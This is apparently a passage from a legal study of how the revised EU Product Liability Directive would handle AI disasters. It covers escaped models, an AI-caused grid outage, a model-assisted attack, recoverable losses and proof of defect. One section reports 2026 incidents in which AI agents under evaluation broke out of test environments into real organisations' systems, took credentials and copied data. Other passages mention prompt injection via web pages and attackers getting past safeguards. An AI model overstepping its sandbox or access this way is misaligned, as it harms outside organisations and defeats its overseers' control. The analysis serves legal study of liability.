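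A model that gets out without human help has not been stolen in this sense. Recital 49 requires that another person caused the model to get out, and an AI model is not a person in law. The company would have to rely on the ordinary exemption and prove that it had not placed the model on the market or put it into service.

### The escaped-model case inside and outside the Union

Suppose first that the company runs its model in a data centre in Sweden, where 300 engineers have used it since January 2027 to write the company's software. In March the company puts the model through a security test. The model gets out and erases files on thousands of home computers. It also disables a hospital's computers, and eleven patients die.

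The company developed the model for its own use, so it is a manufacturer under Article 4(10)(c). Its engineers' work was commercial and took place in the Union, so it put the model into service in January. The company would argue that the harm arose from a test and not from the engineers' work, but the exemption in Article 11(1)(a) makes no such distinction. The exemption would probably not block claims by the patients' families and the owners of the home computers, but these claimants would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused their losses. The hospital could not claim for its own losses, since the Directive compensates only natural persons.

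The date of first use also affects which directive governs. If the engineers had started using the model in November 2026, before the corrected cut-off date, the 1985 Directive would apply. Victims would then face the old doubts about whether software is a product, and they would have to rely on *Veedfald* without the new definition of putting into service. A later substantial modification could bring the model under the new rules if the company then used the modified model commercially in the Union. Under Recital 40, such a modification can result from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning.

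Now suppose the same model runs in Oregon, all 300 engineers work in the United States, and the company has never supplied the model to anyone. The same eleven patients die. This time the company can produce its access records and prove that it never marketed the model or used it in the Union, in which case Article 11(1)(a) exempts it from liability.

The families would have no other defendant under the Directive. There is no importer, because nobody placed the model on the Union market. The company may have an authorised representative in the Union for the models it does sell, but the representative would not be liable for this one, because Article 2(1) excludes products that nobody has marketed or put into service. The representative would therefore not need the exemption in Article 11(1)(a), which mentions only manufacturers and importers. The families could still sue the company for negligence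 under whichever country's law applied.

Selling an older version of the model in Europe would probably not change this result. If the company had retrained the model enough to make it a new product, only the old product would have been sold. But if the changes were small, the victims could argue that the escaped model was the product on sale.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, as well as credentials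 for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion.

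The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, and the model got into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

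Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

The new Directive did not yet apply to any of these models. If it had, OpenAI could have argued that it had only trained and tested its research model, not used it. The agents first reached the internet in May, during training, the stage least likely to count as use. But OpenAI did not intend to release the model, so research was arguably its purpose. The result would then have depended on whether OpenAI had used the model in the EU, for example through European staff.

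If OpenAI had already marketed GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, using the model internally would not have let it rely on Article 11(1)(a), unless a court accepted that the version with reduced safeguards was a different product. The same would be true of any Claude model that Anthropic was selling in Europe when the tests took place.

A claim would most likely have failed anyway because of the type of damage. The known victims were organisations, which cannot claim under the Directive. The companies mostly described unauthorised access and copying, and recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from the destruction or corruption of data. An individual whose personal details were in one of the databases would have to rely on data protection law. The Directive might have helped a private person whose files were erased, but Anthropic reported no such loss, and neither company reported any injuries. The same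 kind of escape into a hospital's systems could have led to claims that the Directive recognises.

The European Commission has instead approached the incidents through the AI Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January and that the Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

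The Directive has no general exemption for research, so claimants under it would not face the same obstacle. Their claim would require a commercial use in the Union, and a commercial lab's research may well qualify. A fine under the AI Act, by contrast, would not compensate anyone. Some members of the European Parliament want new liability rules that would cover testing.

Outside experts have asked for more information about what companies do with their internal models. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said OpenAI should share far more about the breach so that others could learn from it (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report in August, on the same day as an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic urged other labs to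 review their own tests and said that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

The Directive does little to help outsiders find out about an escape. A court can order a company to disclose evidence only after someone has sued and shown that the claim is plausible, and a victim first has to know that an AI model was involved. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

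## Which losses victims can recover

Even victims who have identified a defective AI model and a company liable for it can recover only some of their losses. Article 6 limits compensation to injury, property damage and lost data. These categories fit the attack case fairly well, because most of the harm there is death and injury, but they fit the outage case badly and the slow-harm case not at all.

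### Death and injury

Anyone who suffers bodily harm can claim, including people hurt at work. Wagner points out that professionals and business owners have the same rights as consumers for bodily harm, although the Directive treats them differently for property damage.

Under Article 6(2), an injured person can claim all *material losses*, meaning financial losses, that result from the injury. These include medical expenses, lost income and funeral costs (recital 20). A survivor in the attack case who cannot work for two years could claim two years' earnings and the cost of treatment. Member states set the rules for calculating compensation (recital 23), so the same injury may bring more in one country than in another.

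*Non-material losses*, such as pain and suffering, depend more heavily on national law. The Directive covers them "in so far as they can be compensated for under national law". The European Law Institute takes this to mean that if a state's other liability rules compensate for pain and suffering, the state must also allow compensation for it under the Directive. Wagner thinks the provision leaves the matter to the member states, and regrets that the lawmakers could not agree on a common right. The institute's reading seems closer to the text, which provides that the right to compensation "shall also cover" such losses. On either reading, a state whose law does not compensate for pain and suffering in other cases, such as car crashes, does not have to allow compensation for it after an AI disaster.

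National law also determines what relatives can claim. Recital 27 extends compensation to "indirect victims", people who suffer because of harm to someone else, but only where national law provides for it. This matters a great deal when many people die, because someone killed instantly has no medical bills and most of the money in a fatal claim usually compensates the family for the income the person would have brought home and, in some countries, for grief. Families in the attack case could receive quite different amounts for similar losses, depending on which country's law applied.

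Countries may also differ over deaths that might have happened anyway. Suppose the ambulance dispatch system is down in the outage case, and a man who had a 40% chance of surviving his heart attack with prompt treatment dies at home. Wagner notes that French courts award compensation for a lost chance in product liability cases, and regards this as liability for the injury itself, in proportion to the risk the defendant added, so it should fit within Article 6. In a country without such a rule, the family would struggle to prove that the outage killed him.

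### Psychological harm

Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under Recital 21, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the victim's general state of health and be of a kind that could require therapy or treatment. Courts should consider, among other things, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which lists conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

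The European Law Institute sees the coverage of medically recognised psychological harm as a clarification that may turn out narrower than some national laws. Anxiety or unhappiness below the medical threshold does not count, even if a national court would accept it in another kind of claim. In *Key messages on the European Commission's proposal*, Insurance Europe objected that the law would cover psychological harm without a harmonised definition. The recital's reference to the WHO's classification only partly meets that objection, because the classification is one factor among several.

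In the attack case, people with psychological injuries could outnumber the 50,000 with physical ones. A commuter who escaped without physical injury but developed post-traumatic stress disorder has a claim, but one who was afraid to take the train for a month does not.

A harder case is a mother who was at home during the attack and develops a depressive illness after her son's death. She would argue that the illness is her own personal injury, so Article 6(1)(a) covers it directly. The company would reply that her illness results from her son's death, which makes her an indirect victim who can claim only if national law allows it. The wording of recital 27 favours the company, although her national law may well allow the claim.

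### Property and data

The Directive covers damage to "any property" with three exceptions:

- the defective product itself
- a product that a defective component damages, if the product's manufacturer integrated the component or authorised its integration
- property used exclusively for professional purposes

If a home battery with a built-in AI controller catches fire and destroys a garage, the owner can claim for the garage under the Directive but must rely on the contract of sale for the battery. Wagner defends this rule because the buyer and seller have already agreed in their contract who bears the risk that the product is defective.

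The exception for professional property matters most after a disaster. The 1985 Directive covered property only if it was meant for private use and the owner mainly used it that way. Under the new rule, some private use is enough, and the European Law Institute places the burden of proving exclusively professional use on the defendant. An electrician's van is covered if she also uses it to take her children to school, even if she drives it for work five days a week. But recital 25 refers to property owned by a natural person, so a van owned by her company would not be covered, even if she also used it privately.

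The rule for data is stricter. Article 6(1)(c) covers data "not used for professional purposes", without the word "exclusively", so any professional use rules out compensation. Suppose that in the escaped-model case the model wrecks a freelance translator's laptop, which she also uses to watch films. The laptop is covered as property and her holiday photographs are covered as data, but her address book is not covered because it includes clients as well as friends.

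Even the loss of private data will seldom lead to much compensation. An owner who has a backup or can download the files again for free suffers no material loss (recital 20). Wagner observes that losing wedding photographs for good is not a financial loss, so he expects the new protection to have very little practical effect. Compensation will mainly cover the cost of recovering data, such as a specialist's fee for restoring a hard drive.

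### When lost money counts

A victim can claim lost money if it results from a listed type of damage. Recital 24 excludes *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property or data.

Suppose two hairdressers each lose 800 euros in earnings in the outage case. One fell on an unlit staircase and broke her wrist, and she can recover the money because she lost it through an injury. The other was unhurt but could not run her dryers or take card payments, and she cannot recover her lost earnings.

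Property damage, like an injury, can allow a victim to recover lost income. If a power surge destroys a camera that a self-employed photographer also uses on holiday, she can claim for the camera and, on the wording of Article 6(2), for the bookings she lost before she could replace it. A taxi driver who lost work because he could not charge his electric car has a much weaker claim, because nothing happened to the car. The Directive does not define damage to property, so he could argue that a car nobody can charge counts as damaged. But accepting that argument would leave little of the exclusion in recital 24.

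AI agents that handle money raise the same problem. ActuIA reported that on 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. Customers would still bear these losses under the Directive. The European Law Institute likewise excludes losses from flawed investment software.

Under Recital 24, invasions of privacy and discrimination also should not trigger liability "by themselves". The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of someone who fails a job interview because the recruitment software discriminates, and refers such people to national liability rules and the since-withdrawn AI Liability Directive. However, if the rejection led to a diagnosed depressive illness, the illness would be a listed type of damage.

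### The outage case in figures

The losses in the outage case come to 20 billion euros, besides the 200 deaths. Suppose they divide as follows.

| Loss | Billion euros | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost business | 14 | No: pure economic loss, mostly of companies |
| Damaged business property | 3 | No: exclusively professional use |
| Public emergency costs | 1.5 | No: public bodies are not natural persons |
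| Wages lost by uninjured people | 1 | No: pure economic loss |
| Damaged household property | 0.5 | Yes |

Only the last item is recoverable. It makes up 0.5 of the 20 billion euros, or 2.5%.

Compensation for deaths and injuries comes on top of this. At 300,000 euros per death, the 200 deaths would add 60 million euros. Insurers that have paid for an injured person's treatment may be able to claim in that person's place, but the 1.5 billion euros of emergency costs are for items such as police overtime and mobile generators, which are not part of any injured person's losses.

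The household losses would include spoiled food, burst pipes and appliances that failed when the power came back. If five million households shared these 0.5 billion euros of losses equally, each would lose 100 euros. Under the 1985 Directive they would have recovered nothing, because of the 500-euro deductible. In this example, they could therefore recover the 0.5 billion euros only because the revised Directive abolished the deductible.

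The 2.5% figure depends on how clearly business property can be separated from private property. If a tenth of the damaged business property belonged to self-employed people who also used it privately, another 0.3 billion euros would be recoverable, and the recoverable share would rise to 4%. Lost business makes up 70% of the total, and no plausible adjustment of this kind would make it recoverable.

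### The CrowdStrike outage

A real software failure followed a similar pattern on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update. The update caused an outage that grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets (Gorelick, 2024).

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and monitors the services that can fail. It estimated that health companies lost $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and six airlines about $860 million, while manufacturers, which have far more revenue than any other sector, lost only $36 million. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes these direct losses as lost revenue and increased expenses.

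If the Directive had governed the outage, these companies could have recovered none of the 5.4 billion dollars under it, because they are not natural persons and almost all of the loss was purely economic. A patient whose condition worsened because a hospital postponed an operation could have claimed, but a stranded passenger could not have claimed for a hotel room. The estimate excludes both of these losses, along with those of smaller firms and companies outside the United States. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), Parametrix's full analysis, states that it also excludes the knock-on losses of businesses that relied on the affected companies. The total cost was therefore higher, but businesses could not have recovered these additional losses under the Directive either.

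The affected companies bore most of the loss themselves. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of it. Even insured companies sometimes had trouble getting paid. United Airlines sued one of its insurers over a $5 million share of its claim after seven others had paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

Delta Air Lines put its losses at 500 million dollars and tried to recover them from CrowdStrike, whose lawyer argued that the company owed less than 10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). CrowdStrike relied on a 2022 contract that limited its liability and excluded consequential damages (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence (Reuters,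 *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta at least had a contract with the software's maker, whereas a bakery that lost power in the outage case would have none with the developer of the AI agent.

### Harm to society as a whole

In the slow-harm case, the main obstacle is the type of damage rather than proof. Even if a court were certain that a defective model had swung an election, it could not award compensation under the Directive, because Article 6(1) covers "only" the listed types of damage, which do not include the loss of a fair election or a trustworthy press.

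Some people would also suffer individual losses. A candidate who was defeated because of fabricated videos would lose a salary, which is pure economic loss, and their reputation, which is not on the Directive's list of recoverable damage. Wagner thinks adding privacy, dignity and similar interests to the list would have been a serious mistake, because courts have to weigh them against freedom of speech and the concept of a product defect gives them no way to do this. His argument is good for a disputed news story but weaker for an AI system that publishes someone's medical records, where free speech counts for much less.

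Damage to the labour market fits the Directive's categories even less well. A translator whose clients switch to an AI model loses income but suffers none of the listed types of damage. The model may also be working as its developer intended, so it may not be defective.

The Directive partly covers environmental harm. Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant releases poison into a river. People who fall ill can claim, and so can a householder whose garden is contaminated. A farmer downstream cannot claim for fields used only for farming. Nobody can claim under the Directive for the dead wild fish, because no private person owned them.

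Some gradual, widespread harm may still fall within the Directive. The European Law Institute describes American lawsuits in which users of social media and chatbots, or their families, allege addiction, depression and suicide. About 1,600 plaintiffs joined one federal proceeding, and a coordinated proceeding in California combines more than 1,900 lawsuits. In one of the Californian cases, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. People often discuss the effects of social media as harm to a whole generation, but these plaintiffs sued over injuries to particular people.

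Similar claims about AI models could succeed under Article 6 if the claimants had diagnosed illnesses. The slow-harm case assumes that nobody has one. Even if some people did, they would receive compensation only for that illness, not for the public's loss of trust.

### Reasons for the limits

The recitals give two reasons for these limits. First, the Directive exists to protect natural persons, so it excludes property used only for business (recitals 22 and 25). The second reason is to avoid too many lawsuits, a concern lawyers call the floodgates argument. Recital 22 gives this reason only for excluding data with any professional use.

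The lawmakers gave no reason for excluding pure economic loss, although the floodgates argument is stronger for this kind of loss. Financial losses spread from one business to the next, beyond the reach of any physical damage. When a bakery closes for four days, the mill sells less flour and the haulier has less to carry. If everyone in that chain could sue, a single defect could produce millions of claims, with no obvious limit.

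Wagner also argues that unlimited liability for economic loss would undermine contracts. The dispute between Delta and CrowdStrike is an example. If two companies have agreed on who bears the cost of an outage, and perhaps set the price to reflect that, a product liability claim for lost revenue would let one of them escape the agreement. This argument does not explain why the bakery, which had no such agreement, should go without compensation.

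The recitals do not mention insurability as a reason for Article 6, although it is a common argument for limiting liability. In the debate over the 1985 Directive, supporters of strict liability argued that manufacturers could insure themselves, while others wanted a cap on compensation because every insurance policy has a limit. Wagner rejects the argument for a cap because liability for negligence has no limit, even though the policies that cover it do.

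The argument seems better suited to lost business than to injuries, because an insurer can estimate the cost of an injury more easily than the cost of stopping an economy for four days. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that businesses insure only part of their own losses, though they might be expected to insure more.

Wagner accepts the exclusion of pure economic loss but strongly opposes the exclusion of business property. In his example, a mechanical defect makes a bicycle swerve, and two cars, one in private use and one used only for work, collide while trying to avoid it. Under the Directive, the bicycle's manufacturer must pay for the damage to the first car but not the second. The defect, the accident and the damage are the same, and the manufacturer could not have known how either owner used their car.

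He adds that the rule has no parallel in the general tort law of the member states and began as a concession to industry in 1985. It also creates two systems of liability for one accident, because the owner of the work car must claim under national law. The owner of the work car never negotiated with the bicycle's manufacturer, and the Directive protects a wealthy person's private yacht. These facts weaken a possible defence of the rule, which is that businesses are better able to insure their property and negotiate with suppliers.

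Member states can close this gap themselves. France extended its product liability rules to business property under the 1985 Directive, and the Court of Justice accepted this in 2009. Wagner argues that the new Directive still allows it, because Article 3 prevents states only from changing the level of protection for natural persons. If every country in the outage case had such a rule, recoverable losses would rise from 0.5 to 3.5 billion euros, or 17.5% of the total. Most of the 14 billion euros of lost business would still be excluded, because it came from the loss of power and payments, not from damaged property.

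## Proving a defect and its causal link to a disaster

The families in the attack case suffered losses that Article 6 covers, but to win they must show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. The Directive makes both easier to prove than the 1985 rules did. It helps most when an AI system visibly breaks down, as in the outage case, and least when many people's choices come between the system and the harm.

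### What makes a general-purpose model defective

Under Article 7, a court has to decide how much safety the public may expect from a product. The Directive applies this general test to all defects, whereas American law separates manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings. The American categories still help show why defects in AI are hard to prove. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specification, such as a flaw in one bottle out of a million. Wagner points out that such cases are simple because the court can compare the product with the specification. All copies of an AI model share the same weights, so if a model is dangerous, the danger nearly always comes from its design, and the court needs another standard to judge it by.

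Courts disagree about how to judge whether a product is defective. According to Wagner, the German Federal Court of Justice weighs the cost of a further safety measure against the harm it would have prevented, while the French Cour de cassation has refused to weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks. Wagner thinks some weighing is unavoidable, since nobody is entitled to maximum safety and people have no specific expectations of unfamiliar products. The European Law Institute expects the dispute to last until the EU Court of Justice resolves it.

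Suppose a filter would have blocked the attacker's questions, but would also have refused one in fifty harmless questions from chemistry students. A court that weighs a filter's drawbacks against its benefits would probably decide that the lower risk of a mass killing outweighs this nuisance. A court that skips this comparison would ask only whether the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to explain weapons to strangers. Both would probably find the model defective without the filter. They are more likely to disagree about a filter that makes the model useless to working chemists.

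The European Law Institute reads Article 7 as concerned with how software behaves, so claimants do not have to find the fault inside the model, and a court need not compare the code with some correct version. This helps claimants considerably when the software is a neural network, where no single line of code contains the fault. But the institute warns that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, so showing that a model caused damage does not prove it was defective.

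Some of the circumstances in Article 7(2) matter more for AI models than for most products. The court considers how the company presents the product, so a developer that advertises its model's refusal to help with weapons raises the level of safety that the public may expect. A court normally judges a product by the standards of the day it was first marketed, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the court applies the standards of the day that control ends. A developer that runs a model on its own servers still controls it on the day of the attack, so it cannot defend itself by showing that its safeguards were adequate two years earlier. A developer that published the weights may have given up control much sooner.

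If a model learns to behave dangerously after its release, the European Law Institute thinks its ability to learn may itself be the defect. A cybersecurity weakness can also be a defect (recital 32). In the outage case, if the agent obeyed instructions that someone had hidden in a web page, a court could find it defective because of that vulnerability, even if it otherwise worked perfectly.

Claimants will also cite *Boston Scientific*, a ruling about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. German health insurers wanted the manufacturer to pay for replacing patients' devices, although nobody had shown that those particular devices were faulty. Michelmores' *What constitutes defective product* explains that one question was whether a device is defective if it belongs to a group with a significantly higher risk of failure than normal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a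 court may treat every device in such a group as defective. The Court's *Where a medical device has a potential defect* (2015) explains that the manufacturer then has to pay for replacement where this is necessary to restore the expected level of safety.

Claimants hardly need the rule about series, because copies of a model are identical. The Court's reason for the rule, the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", is more useful to them. *Don't skip a beat*, a commentary on the case, considers that passage very significant. A model that can help to kill thousands of people arguably has such a potential too, which would justify very high expectations of its safeguards. But West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads the ruling as limited to products with peculiar functions that vulnerable people use. Most chatbot users are not in the position of a heart patient, and the victims of the attack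 were not users. The ruling therefore supports a demanding standard for dangerous capabilities but does not establish one.

### Whether a breach of the AI Act proves a defect

A claimant who can prove a breach of safety law may avoid the argument about public expectations. Under Article 10(2)(b), the court must presume a defect if the product does not comply with "mandatory product safety requirements" meant to protect against the kind of damage the victim suffered.

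The obvious candidates are the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

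Probably not all of these count as *product* safety requirements. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) separates rules about the product's characteristics, such as its robustness and cybersecurity, from rules about the company's procedures, such as documentation and risk management. The law firm thinks the first kind should count and the second probably should not. The wording of Article 10(2)(b) supports this distinction because it applies only if the product fails to comply, whereas most of Article 55 is about what the company must do.

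The line is not easy to hold, however. Freshfields itself later gives the lack of a risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption. Claimants can also point to recital 46, which includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. A missing log injures nobody, so the lawmakers cannot have meant only rules that make a product directly safer. (Developers would answer that a logging function is at least part of the product.)

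The duty to mitigate systemic risks is probably the best one for claimants to rely on. It applies to the developer, but a developer can hardly fulfil it without changing the model or the safeguards around it. If a company's own tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon, and the company released the model with no safeguard, the product itself would not comply with the law. A late incident report, by contrast, would be a breach by the company only.

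The breached rule must also be meant to guard against the harm that occurred. In Wagner's example, a diesel car that crashes is not defective merely because it violates clean-air rules. Developers might argue that rules on systemic risk protect society, not individuals. That argument seems weak in the attack case, because recital 110 of the AI Act lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and weapons kill individuals. But if the attacker was an ordinary paying customer, the victims' families could not rely on a breach of the duty to secure the model against theft.

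Claimants would still have to prove the breach, and the AI Act does not define how much mitigation is enough. Wagner calls even the Act's requirements for high-risk systems extremely soft and malleable. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the code is voluntary, so departing from it is not in itself a breach. If a regulator restricted the model after the attack, that would count as evidence of a defect, though under recital 34 such measures do not by themselves create a presumption of defectiveness.

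Complying with the AI Act does not protect a developer from liability. Article 11(1)(d) of the Directive provides a defence only if the product was defective because it complied with the law, and the AI Act's duties are so general that they will seldom force a company to build something unsafe.

### How the evidence rules work

The claimant initially bears the ordinary burden of proof and, in the attack case, has very little evidence. The families may have only a police statement that the attacker used a certain company's model. The company probably holds the records of the attacker's conversations, the results of its safety tests and any internal warnings.

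The first step is disclosure under Article 9. Once the claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The police statement and a few recovered messages might be enough. The company may have to compile new documents from its data (recital 42), and the court can require it to present complicated material in an understandable form. Trade secrets are not a reason to refuse, but the court can restrict who sees them. The Reed Smith survey predicts that the paperwork companies produce for the AI Act will become important evidence in these cases.

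Article 9 lets the families request evidence only from the defendant, so national law determines whether they can get records from a cloud provider or another AI company. The defendant can also request evidence from the families.

With the disclosed evidence, the claimants can try to use one of the presumptions.

| Rule | What the claimant has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
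| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage, in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| Article 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

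The presumption for obvious malfunctions suits the outage case, because if an agent assigned to balance a power grid switches it off, the malfunction is clear without expert evidence. The presumption does not suit the attack case, where the model did what its user asked.

The presumption of causation in Article 10(3) applies only if the damage is typical of the defect, and recital 47 refers courts primarily to similar cases. A court that has seen twenty fires from the same kind of battery can presume the battery caused the next fire. The presumption is weakest for the unprecedented disasters people fear most from AI, because there are no similar cases.

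Article 10(4) is therefore likely to matter most. The claimants have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, but they do not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works (recital 48). They also have to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The Directive does not define "likely". Recital 48 contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national law often requires, so "more probable than not" seems a natural reading. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% probable that a defect caused a death. A court that normally requires near certainty would dismiss the claim under its usual rules, but under Article 10(4) it would presume the causal link.

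Freshfields considers this a reversal of the burden of proof in practice. That is a slight overstatement, because showing that a defect is likely may be the hardest part of the case, and the European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 48 that they wanted to avoid a reversal. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, advocates a strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems.

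The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and can also dispute that proof was excessively difficult. It might rebut a presumed defect with tests in which the model reliably refused requests like the attacker's. It might rebut a presumed causal link by using the conversation records to show that the attacker had finished the weapon before first using the model. No presumption covers the damage itself or which company's model the attacker used.

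Courts can also draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence without any of these presumptions. The Court of Justice accepted this under the 1985 Directive in *Sanofi Pasteur*. Mr W received a hepatitis B vaccine between late 1998 and mid-1999, developed symptoms in August 1999 and was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis the next year. The Paris Court of Appeal dismissed his family's claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease.

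According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017), a national court may infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence even without scientific consensus. For a vaccine, such evidence could include the short time between vaccination and illness, the absence of the disease in the family, and a significant number of similar reports. The defect must be the most plausible explanation for the damage. The Court also prohibited national rules that automatically treat causation as proved when certain facts are present. A member state therefore could not pass a law that treats an AI model as the cause of an attack whenever the attacker had used it.

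Smillie, Eccleston-Turner and Cooper, in *C-621/15*, accuse the Court of distorting scientific knowledge and of indifference to science. Their objection has less force in the attack case, because the question there is what one person did with one model, and records may answer that better than any population study could.

### Weak safeguards against criminals

Article 13(1) prevents a company from paying less compensation because a third party also contributed to the damage, but it applies only if a defect was one of the causes. If weak safeguards were a defect and helped to cause the 10,000 deaths, the developer owes full compensation for all of them, even though the attacker is far more to blame. The developer owes nothing if the safeguards were not defective or their weakness made no difference. The same rule would apply in the outage case if the grid operator had carelessly given the agent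 too much access. Only the fault of the victims, or of people they are responsible for, can reduce their compensation (Article 13(2)).

The developer would argue that its model was a useful tool that somebody turned into a weapon, as can happen with a lorry or fertiliser. The recitals give this argument some support. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the examples in recital 31 are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Recital 46 refers to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and mass murder is unlawful even if it is predictable.

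The families could reply that recital 46 explains the presumption for obvious malfunctions, whereas Article 7(2) requires the court to consider all the circumstances. They could also cite recital 55's example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Exploiting one is usually a crime, so the lawmakers accepted that the public may expect products to withstand some criminal attacks.

A hacked product works against its owner, while the model in the attack case did what its user wanted. A court might decide the case on this difference, but it should matter little for the people who died, because the Directive protects them whether or not they used the product. The families' argument is probably enough to establish that missing safeguards *can* be a defect in a model with dangerous capabilities, but it is harder to say how good the safeguards must be.

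Much would depend on how the attacker obtained the help. If the model answered a plain request for a weapon, the families would have a strong case. If the attacker spent months inventing a way around well-tested safeguards, the public was probably not entitled to expect more, and the developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness. If users had posted the method online a month before the attack, the case would be closer to the first situation, because the developer could have updated the model and did not. Under Article 7(3), showing that a competitor had better safeguards would not by itself prove a defect.

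Open-weight models make a defect harder to prove because users can remove the safeguards. The families would have to argue that the model was defective as released, for example because its developer could have left the most dangerous material out of the training data. The developer would answer that it supplied a model with working safeguards and that someone else made the version the attacker used. If the developer foresaw how easily people would remove the safeguards, the families seem to have the stronger argument, but this depends heavily on what the alternatives were and what they would have cost.

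### Whether the model's help made a difference

Even a clear defect leads to liability only if it helped to cause the deaths. The court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the model had refused. Developers will argue that the same information was in textbooks or that the attacker was already an expert.

Suppose an attacker of this kind would succeed 10% of the time without the model and 40% of the time with it. Assuming the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, 10 of every 40 successful attacks made with its help would have succeeded anyway. The probability that the help was necessary for this attack is then 30/40, or 75%. That should be enough under Article 10(4), but perhaps not under a stricter national standard. If the attacker was a trained chemist with a 30% chance of succeeding without the model and still a 40% chance with it, the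 probability falls to 10/40, or 25%, and the claim fails.

All 10,000 claims would depend on this one estimate, so the families would tend to win or lose together. Some national laws might allow partial compensation instead, as French law does for a lost chance of recovery.

The developer's argument that the attacker didn't need the model is weaker if the model made the attack larger. Suppose the attacker could have killed 500 people alone but killed 10,000 with the model's help. Nobody can know which victims would have died anyway, but for each of them the probability that the help was decisive is 95%. An assistant that finds the mistake in a particular plan also provides help that general information in a library does not, and conversation records may show exactly where the attacker was stuck.

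The developer might also argue that a rival's model would have given the same help. If every company could use this argument, none would be liable as long as several sold equally dangerous models. The attacker did not use the rival's model, which is a good reason to disregard the argument, but the Directive contains no rule on the point. The European Law Institute reports significant differences between national laws on how to treat several possible causes. If the attacker used two defective models and needed both, the companies would be jointly liable for all the damage.

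National laws also require more than a factual link. The damage may have to be a foreseeable or sufficiently direct result of the defect, and a deliberate crime by someone else might break the causal chain. The institute notes that the Directive does not address harm that software causes by prompting a person to act. However, national rules must not undermine the Directive, and a rule that every crime breaks the chain would make recital 55's hacking example pointless.

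The institute also cites a 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller, which treats other people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of the software's operation. On this approach, the attacker's use of the instructions would not break the chain of causation if the developer could have foreseen it.

### Why diffuse harm fails

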